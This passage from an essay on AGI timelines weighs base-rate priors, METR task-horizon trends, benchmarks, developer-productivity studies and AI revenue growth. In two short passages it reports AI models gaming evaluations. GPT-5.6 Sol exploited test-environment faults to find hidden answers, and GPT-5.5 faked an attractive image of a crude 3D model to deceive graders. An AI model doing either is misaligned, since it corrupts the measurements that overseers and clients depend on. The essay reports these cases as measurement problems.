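None of these starting points reaches 15 percent, so a forecaster who gives that number has probably already counted some evidence about AI systems themselves. Getting from the same starting points to 60 percent requires evidence considerably stronger than 8.5 to 1.

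A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, called the method useless because there was never a clear "first trial" from which to estimate the chance that later ones would succeed. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of identical attempts. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about 50 years its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. That answers the objection to the model's structure, but the choice of 1/300 is still a guess, and Davidson says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. The method can show that history alone doesn't justify 60 percent, but it can't settle whether the starting point should be 2 percent or 10 percent.

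### Whether ignorance implies a late date

Benson-Tilsen has a different argument for a low starting probability. He thinks general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms, which computer hardware does not contain by default, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have all or most of them. He therefore favors a fairly uninformed view, shifted somewhat towards earlier dates, which spreads the probability over a long period.

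The last step is a sound objection to 60 percent, because putting most of the probability into one five-year window is a specific claim that ignorance can't support. But the same ignorance leaves real probability on early dates. Forecasters are like a traveller who knows where she is and how fast she is going but not how far away the town is, so she can neither predict that she will arrive within the hour nor rule it out.

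The early years' share of the probability depends on how a forecaster spreads it over time. Spreading it evenly over the next 100 years gives the first five years 5 percent, and spreading it evenly over 500 years gives them 1 percent. An equally ignorant forecaster might think that AGI is as likely to take between one and ten years as between ten and 100. If she spreads her probability evenly over ratios of time in this way, the first five years get 35 percent. Davidson warns that an even spread over years makes sense only for someone who can name a date by which AGI will almost certainly exist, since otherwise the yearly chance is as arbitrary as the end date.

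Ignorance is therefore compatible with an estimate of 5, 15 or even 35 percent, and Benson-Tilsen's 1 percent must come mainly from his belief that several ideas are missing. Suppose two are missing and Laplace's rule gives each a 6.7 percent chance of being found within five years. If they are independent, the chance of finding both is 0.4 percent, close to the lower end of his estimate. If one breakthrough would supply both, the chance is still 6.7 percent.

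Davidson shows how strong the assumption of independence is. If AGI had 1,000 independent parts and researchers had completed 997, their success would give no reason to expect the last three to be easy.

### When evidence moves the odds

An observation that is equally probable whether or not AGI is near has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds. One of Demski's early arguments had this problem. He described GPT-1 in 2018 as writing at roughly elementary-school level, GPT-4 in 2023 at roughly undergraduate level and Claude 3 Opus in 2024 at roughly graduate level. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that these models learn mostly from human writing, so they could easily reach the human range and stall there, and their progress up to that point would look the same whether or not AGI was near. Demski agreed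 that this invalidated the argument as he had written it, and turned to newer training methods that might let models go beyond the human range.

Benson-Tilsen has a more general complaint, which he calls the "missing update". When a language model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought, but they should also conclude that the task needs less general intelligence.

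Suppose two forecasters start at 15 percent and agree that fluent conversation by now was 95 percent likely if AGI is near. They disagree only about how likely it was if AGI is not near. One says 20 percent, because she thinks fluency requires most of what general intelligence requires. Her likelihood ratio is 4.75, so she moves to 46 percent. The other says 80 percent, because he thinks fluency is easy to achieve. His likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so he moves to 17 percent.

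Demski partly accepts the complaint. In 2016 he had expected conversation this fluent to come with much more real understanding, and he was surprised when it didn't. But the complaint is easy to abuse, because a sceptic who decides after every success that the task was easy all along will never have to change his mind. The 80 percent is credible only if the sceptic would have given it before the models could hold a conversation.

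The absence of an expected result is also evidence. Davidson imagines a button whose behavior is set by a fair coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80 percent chance of making a pop, and if it landed tails, a 1 percent chance. A silent press is therefore 20 percent likely after heads and 99 percent likely after tails, so one silent press lowers the probability of heads from 50 percent to 17 percent. Similarly, a forecaster who would raise her estimate if AI passed some test by a given date should lower it if AI hasn't passed by then, by an amount that depends on how confidently she expected it to pass.

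### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a developer finds a better training method, and its next model sets records on ten benchmarks. Suppose also that the method was 62 percent likely to appear by now if AGI is near and 50 percent likely if it isn't, and that it produces all ten records if it appears and none if it doesn't. Each record then has a likelihood ratio of 62/50, or 1.24. A forecaster who starts at 15 percent and treats the ten records as independent gets a combined ratio of 1.24^10, or about 8.6, and arrives at 60 percent. But she could infer from the first record that the method existed and that the other nine would follow, so those nine added no evidence. The correct ratio for all ten is 1.24, which takes her to 18 percent.

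Real benchmarks fall between these extremes because each tests something slightly different. The forecaster can account for the overlap by judging each new result *given* the results already known. If each of the nine later records still had a ratio of 1.05 given the earlier ones, the combined ratio for all ten would be about 1.9, and she would end at 25 percent. To estimate the dependence, she can ask what score she would have predicted on the second test after seeing the first. If that prediction would have been nearly right, the second result adds little evidence.

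A forecaster can also count evidence twice if her starting probability already includes it. If she bases that probability on computing power used rather than years passed, the rapid growth of training runs has already raised it. She can't count that growth again as new evidence, but she can count what the larger models turned out to be able to do.

The evidence for late AGI also needs to be checked for overlap. Benson-Tilsen says that current models perform poorly on truly novel tasks, need far more data than people do, and fail to combine what they know as a person with the same knowledge would. Demski agrees, but he thinks these weaknesses may share a cause, such as insufficient size. If they do, they should lower the estimate much less than three separate weaknesses would, and one improvement could remove them all.

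## Extrapolating from test results and task length

The best-known evidence for early AGI is a chart that METR first published in March 2025. For each leading AI model, METR estimates how long a task the model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the same task. That length has doubled every few months. The trend can easily be extended to 2030, but it is hard to say whether a model that could complete tasks of the projected length would be AGI.

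Most AI tests don't provide a long-term trend to extrapolate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace any given test, and scores on the harder test that replaces it can't be compared with the old ones. METR instead put easy and hard tasks on a single scale, based on how long they take people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

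METR starts with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person about a second and the hardest more than 20 hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a long one, in which a programmer must process payments from different time zones and currencies, match them by approximate rules and avoid duplicates. Human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to do it.

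METR gets such times by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks with broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives a slow outlier less weight than an ordinary average would. If METR has no usable time for a task, a researcher estimates one.

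Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. From these results METR estimates the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. In an analysis of its own statistical choices, METR (2026) gives the formula as a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which simplifies to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

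METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the model's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon, the task length at which the curve gives 0.8, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50 percent horizon is 17.4 hours and the 80 percent horizon is 3.1 hours. These imply a success curve with a slope of about 0.8. On that curve, the model would complete a one-hour task about 91 percent of the time.

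A 17-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its 50 percent horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

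### The series and its doubling time

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50 percent horizon at 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and just over three and a half hours for GPT-5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies its figures from METR's data file, gives these values for later models, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
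|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
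| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The intervals show how much a model's result might have changed if METR had used a different set of similar tasks. They are so wide that the order of most of these models is uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to double the previous record, METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

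METR published its newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but he doesn't give a success rate. If that rate is 50 percent, a work week is about what we would expect from a model released five months after Mythos Preview if task length doubles every four months.

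The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. With its larger task collection, METR estimated 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. After METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, the estimate since 2023 was about 129 days (interval 104 to 158). Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months.

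Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old collection and is 131 days on the new one, mainly because the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had just 14 tasks. The new collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, recent models look better than they are and part of the acceleration is not real.

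A four-month doubling time for task length is still the better guide to the next year or two, because it reflects how developers train models now. Seven months is a reasonable guess if the gains from reinforcement learning on checkable answers start to run out.

### From three hours to a work-year

The extrapolation below starts from Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours, which METR published in May 2026. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, or 2,000 a year. A work-month is 54 times as long as 3.1 hours, so the horizon must double about 5.75 times to reach it. A work-year is 645 times as long and needs 9.3 doublings.

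| 80 percent horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

Mid-2030 is 50 months after the starting date. By then, the 80 percent horizon would reach about nine work-years if it doubled every four months, or about two and a half work-months if it doubled every seven. To reach one work-year, it has to double at least every 5.4 months.

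The dates depend much more on the pace of doubling than on the starting value. Mythos Preview's interval runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, about one doubling in each direction. One doubling moves each date by about four months at the faster pace and seven at the slower one. The starting value might well be too high, since it comes from a single model whose 80 percent horizon was twice that of the next best.

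The same arithmetic counts against the earliest dates. A four-month doubling gives an 80 percent horizon of about 100 hours at the end of 2027, or two and a half work-weeks. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 35 to 65 percent for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 therefore depends on the trend speeding up, chiefly because AI accelerates AI research.

### Which horizon would amount to AGI

A task horizon of a work-month or a work-year is not a known threshold for AGI. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours thinks a model with a work-month horizon on METR's tasks may be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer. He expects that a model able to do year-long coding tasks could probably manage days or weeks of messier knowledge work, which he calls close to AGI but not quite there.

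In an article on the method's limits, one of its main designers explains why the data can't settle the matter. METR (2026) notes that all its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job without any. None of METR's tasks involve interaction with a person, so the three-year figure is compatible with either interpretation.

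A work-year could be too high a bar, because few professionals go a year without advice or correction. A model that can reliably do a month's work and then respond to comments might do most of their work. But a work-year could also be too low a bar, because AGI has to cover nearly all cognitive work and METR mostly measures software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other domains, including self-driving and visual computer use, which means operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. The horizon was about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images.

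Closing a gap of 40 to 100 times takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the gap stayed that wide, models improving at the four-month pace would reach a work-month of visual computer use in the first half of 2030, just before the deadline. At the seven-month pace, they would not reach it until late 2032 at the earliest. The gap may have narrowed since METR measured it. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Fable 5 has finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in 50 hours, which is around human level, using only the images on the screen.

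### Whether the trend is faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. Their main argument is that an AGI could complete a task of any length a person can, so its horizon would be infinite. On this view, the curve must bend upwards at some point, because an exponential curve can't reach infinity in a finite time. A related argument is that somebody who can manage a month-long project already has most of the skills for a year-long one, such as planning, noticing mistakes and changing course. If the same holds for AI, going from a month to a year should be easier than going from one minute to 12 minutes.

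We can't tell from this argument when the bend begins. In 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the record much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which, unlike an exponential, reaches infinity at a definite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so that result can't rule out a later slowdown.

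Even a slight speedup or slowdown in successive doublings has a large effect on the forecast. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon reaches a work-year around June 2028 and becomes infinite in September 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer, the horizon reaches a work-year in early 2031. The intervals in METR's measurements are far too wide to distinguish these cases today. The AI Futures Project's timelines model has a setting for how much harder or easier each doubling gets, and METR notes that changing it can move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. A forecast that assumes a faster-than-exponential trend is therefore based mostly on the argument about skills and only slightly on the data.

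### Errors in the measurement

METR's task collection is too easy for the best models. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reports, and none takes over 30 hours. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon is above that limit but its 80 percent horizon is not, which is a good reason to extrapolate from the 80 percent horizon.

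When a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the collection, the estimate depends heavily on how METR fits the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks. When METR recalculated its horizons with every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only turned failures into passes. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A few careless failures had made the original curve too flat, so it crossed 80 percent at too short a task length and 50 percent at too long a one. Other reasonable fits lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

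These errors matter less for the trend than for the estimate of any one model. The tasks models can complete have grown from seconds to many hours long, so even an error of a factor of two is small compared with the total growth. Human timings are also noisy. METR estimates that one person's time on a task is within a factor of three of the true length only about 80 percent of the time.

Cheating makes horizon estimates more uncertain than curve fitting does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In some attempts it exploited faults in the test environment to find the hidden checks or answers. The 50 percent horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and above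 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress at the four-month pace. Other models cheat too. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16 percent of the apparent successes were illegitimate.

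Other objections concern what the tasks leave out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR itself says the tasks differ from real work, partly because they are scored automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely punish a mistake. Marcus rejects human time as a measure of difficulty for a machine, and METR agrees that it is a very imperfect one. In a test that OpenAI built from paid freelance jobs, a job's price did not correlate with whether the model succeeded, although more expensive jobs presumably take people longer.

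METR has found that models do worse on its messier tasks, which look more like ordinary work, but Todd reports that they have improved on those tasks at a similar rate. If so, the dates in the table would be later for messy work, but the pace of improvement would be the same. The November update gives more reason for doubt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, and a horizon measured on checkable work can keep doubling for years without measuring how fast models are improving at judgement.

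### The Epoch Capabilities Index and saturated tests

The research group Epoch AI measures AI progress more broadly with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 points in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The index agrees well with METR's recent trend. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double about every 4.3 months. The agreement is reassuring because the index covers far more than METR's few long tasks. But it isn't independent confirmation, because forecasters derived the rule from models that METR had already measured, and both measures use tasks with clear answers. Naam thinks the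 conversion greatly overstates what AI can do in real work.

Whether the index has accelerated again in 2026 depends partly on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says the public record could be read as a single jump with Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but that this reading doesn't hold if Anthropic's unreleased models are counted.

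AI has beaten individual tests even faster. In ARC-AGI-3, a system must work out how unfamiliar interactive puzzles function, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9 percent with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. GPT-6 Astra also exhausted FrontierMath Tier 4 that month, where the best score in July 2025 had been about 5 percent. In August 2025, Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, so progress came more than three years sooner than he expected.

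Forecasters who made that kind of mistake should expect faster progress on the next test as well. But a saturated test shows very little about the distance to AGI. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't measure how much more the model could do or how much it still lacks. Test designers also choose the difficulty. METR says that it and most other test designers mainly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. A test that lasts a year or two has therefore lasted about as long as its designers intended, and models could keep saturating new tests at that rate while AGI remained decades away.

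The choice of test questions also creates a selection effect. Designers prefer questions that a computer can mark, and developers can use that same kind of question for reinforcement learning. Second Thoughts gives an older example of a misleading high score. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

### How far the trend moves a forecast

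If AGI will arrive by mid-2030, the probability of seeing a horizon in 2026 that doubles every four months, with no sign of slowing, is perhaps 80 percent. If AGI will *not* arrive by then, the probability of the same record is perhaps 30 or 40 percent, because developers would be training models on checkable tasks in either case. These guesses give a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 2.7. The index and the saturated tests raise the ratio only slightly, because the same advances in training produced all three results.

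A forecaster who estimated 15 percent before seeing this evidence should raise that to between 26 and 32 percent, unless the 15 percent already accounted for the trend, in which case it should stay the same. One who started from the 7 percent that Laplace's rule gives should move to between 13 and 17 percent.

To move from 15 to 60 percent on this evidence alone, a forecaster would have to believe there was less than a 10 percent chance of seeing this record if AGI was not coming by mid-2030. That belief is hard to defend because the same models that can finish a week's worth of programming can't design a single evaluation that METR's staff would use.

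## Whether success on tests carries over to real jobs

The strongest economic case for a low estimate is compatible with nearly all the test results. AI could master clearly defined tasks but not messy work that takes months, as in the long scenario in Todd's guide for 80,000 Hours. Todd thinks faster progress is likelier, but he explains why this could happen. Messy work often depends on a lot of context, has no quickly checkable answer for reinforcement learning to reward, and hardly appears in the training data. Most knowledge jobs are largely made up of such work. A software engineer, for example, spends much of the week working out what to build, coordinating with colleagues and making sense of a huge existing codebase.

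If this is right, people in 2030 will have excellent AI assistants but not AGI. Progress would then slow further, because once AI had automated all the tasks whose results can be checked, revenue would stop growing, free models would become as good as paid ones, and investors would have less reason to fund the next generation.

AI has replaced few jobs so far, but that could be because of slow adoption rather than missing ability. Legal requirements, old habits and customers who prefer a human could keep even an AGI out of many offices for years. If AGI appeared tomorrow, a test made of real work would show the difference as soon as somebody ran it, while employment and company profits might not show it for years.

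### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose coding takes up half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that used to take ten hours now takes half an hour of coding and five hours of everything else. That is 5.5 hours in total, so the engineer's output rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, output would only double. In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, total output rises by a factor of

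1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

The formula explains how an impressive tool can have a modest effect, and why a modest effect is weak evidence about the future. An AI that did half of a job instantly would double output, one that did 90 percent would raise it tenfold, and one that did 99 percent would raise it a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last human parts of the job. The sceptic therefore also has to argue that the human share will stay large until 2030, which doesn't follow from the formula.

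### What happened when programmers used AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks. The 16 programmers who took part had worked on their projects for five years on average. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted almost 40 percent. AI increased the time by 19 percent, yet the programmers still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20 percent.

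This was a hard setting for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the people working on them knew them intimately. The result fits the argument about context well. It should also make forecasters wary of any estimate of AI's usefulness that comes from asking its users.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by 18 percent for the 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent for the 47 new developers (from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase).

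METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Many programmers wouldn't give up AI, which is some evidence that it had become more useful, although the first trial showed that programmers can be very wrong about how much it helps them.

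A much larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are batches of code changes that colleagues have approved. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

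Some of that increase would have happened anyway. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for firm-wide changes in the same month, the factor fell to 1.46. Two stricter methods, which use only people who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison, gave increases of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. AI seems to have raised output substantially, but the exact amount is uncertain.

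The firm's bottleneck was review. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent, while AI came to review 84 percent. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would miss defects that take longer to appear. Either the AI reviewers are about as good as the human ones and AI removed a human bottleneck within months, or they are worse and the firm relaxed its standards. In code repositories (project archives) created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent. In older ones, where context matters more, the estimate was 12 percent and was not clearly different from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain some of the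 difference.

Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But projects increased by only 50 percent, and releases, the packaged versions that go out to users, by 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

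Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. At 0.25, if the two start with equal weight and human effort stays the same, ten times as much code raises final output by only 26 percent. The engineer in the earlier example gained more because she could spend the hours she saved on the rest of her job.

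These results support the sceptic's account of the present. They are less informative about 2030, since the elasticity describes how people and AI worked together between 2022 and early 2026, when people still had to review and release nearly everything. It is also unclear whether the new apps lack an audience because they are bad or because users need time to discover them, and the second explanation has nothing to do with AI's abilities.

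### Tests built from paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* avoids most of this ambiguity by giving AI agents whole freelance projects. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, including logos, animations, architectural plans, reports and web apps. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

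The best agent managed this on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 percent, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* from the Center for AI Safety. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8 percent.

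The Center says the score doubles every three months, but a percentage can't keep doubling for long. Odds are easier to extrapolate, and the best agent's odds of success rose from about 0.026 to 0.70 in a little over a year. At that rate, the best score would pass 90 percent in late summer 2027. But this date depends heavily on one exceptional model. If the current score were 21.3 percent, the date would be mid-2028.

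This progress weakens the part of the economic case based on the lack of checkable answers, because scores rose even though no computer can check whether a logo or an animation is good enough for a client. The part about context and long projects still holds, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or that takes a long time to evaluate, and every project comes with a written brief and the necessary files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that tasks like these are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

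The index gives another reason to doubt that time horizons are useful outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In July the models still couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would have taken a person hours. So a forecaster can't tell from the length of a job when AI will be able to do it.

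Human evaluators remain essential to such tests. When the Center had an AI system grade the projects, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, almost three times the 6.3 percent from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 had produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge could discover the fake only by opening the model. The problem is milder in OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many professions on which AI has also improved rapidly. Its automated grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

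Tests with checkable outcomes give scores in the same broad range as the newest Remote Labor Index score. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, and the six best models each pass between 41 and 46 percent of them. None of these models is close to doing almost all cognitive work at a skilled level. Slow adoption can't explain the shortfall, since the agents attempted every task.

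### Whether AI has to learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in 2025 that the main thing models lack is the ability to learn on the job. A new employee is often of little use in the first month but valuable after a year, having built up context, examined their own failures and found small improvements. A model's parameters don't change during a working day, and whatever it worked out is lost unless somebody saves it as text. Patel also noted that AI companies pay for training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a spreadsheet, which they would hardly need to do if models were about to start learning such skills at work.

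The best reply is that AI may not have to learn the way people do. A model that can take in enough text at once could read the project's entire history every morning, and 80,000 Hours thinks larger pretraining runs and longer inputs might together be enough. Developers can also train the next model on tasks that agents complete successfully, so each release may benefit from the experience of thousands of agents. Such training works less well for knowledge that only one firm has, such as why a particular client must never receive an invoice in December.

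The Remote Labor Index shows that, since Patel made the argument, models have become able to do a good deal of paid work without this ability. But a freelancer with a clear brief needs less inside knowledge than almost any other worker, so that result doesn't refute his argument. The study by He and colleagues may even support it. The estimated effect of AI on a developer's output grew from a factor of 1.51 after three months to 1.99 after nine. A natural explanation is that the developers learned how to use the tools, which would mean that the people were learning on the job rather than the models. But the models also improved over those months, and the data can't separate the two causes.

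Patel's objection is the best remaining reason to doubt AGI by mid-2030. It doesn't justify an estimate near zero, because developers are already working on the problem and have more than three years left.

### Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil expects AGI to take decades, though he thinks AI will eventually transform society. 80,000 Hours calls his 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multidecade AI timelines*, probably the most influential case against near-term AGI. Erdil thinks a remote worker needs other abilities besides reasoning, such as staying on course through a long project and handling images and ordinary software, and that each may require another large increase in computing power.

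According to a related argument, AI can learn some important tasks only from years of real use. Innovation would then depend on learning by doing throughout the economy, including in physical work that must wait for better robots. Slow adoption would hold back AI's abilities and so delay AGI, because AI would have to work in places like hospitals and factories to learn what people there know.

Todd replies that developers can do most of the training in virtual environments, and he credits better environments with much of the recent progress. Some of these abilities have also improved quickly since Erdil wrote. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7 percent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and a model that improves steadily on one test could still be far from able to do real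 jobs.

Erdil's argument is therefore a weaker reason to expect AGI to take decades than it was in early 2025. It is still a plausible account of how AGI could fail to arrive by 2030, since a five-year lag in a single ability would be enough to delay it.

### What ten trillion dollars a year would mean

Todd also bases an argument for a high estimate on revenue. The leading AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has more than tripled annually for over four years. If that growth continues, revenue will reach $10 trillion around 2030. He argues that AI earning that much could probably do most remote work. He considers revenue the hardest measure to game, because customers won't keep paying for a product that doesn't help them. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said in January 2026 that AI's writing turned to garbage after the first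 few sentences. By May he was saying that AI agents did in hours or days what had taken people with finance doctorates weeks or months.

Growth has accelerated from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, and to a yearly rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. The table extrapolates from $100 billion at the end of September 2026.

| Yearly growth | Revenue reaches $1 trillion | Revenue reaches $10 trillion |
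|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Early 2030 | Mid-2033 |
| Threefold | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |
| 5.5-fold | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

To reach $10 trillion by mid-2030, revenue would have to grow about 3.4-fold every year. It is growing faster than that now, but the pace gets harder to sustain as the amounts increase. If revenue tripled in the final year, customers would have to spend almost $7 trillion more than the year before. They would do so only if AI had become far more capable, so anyone who extrapolates the revenue to show that AI will be capable is already assuming much of that capability.

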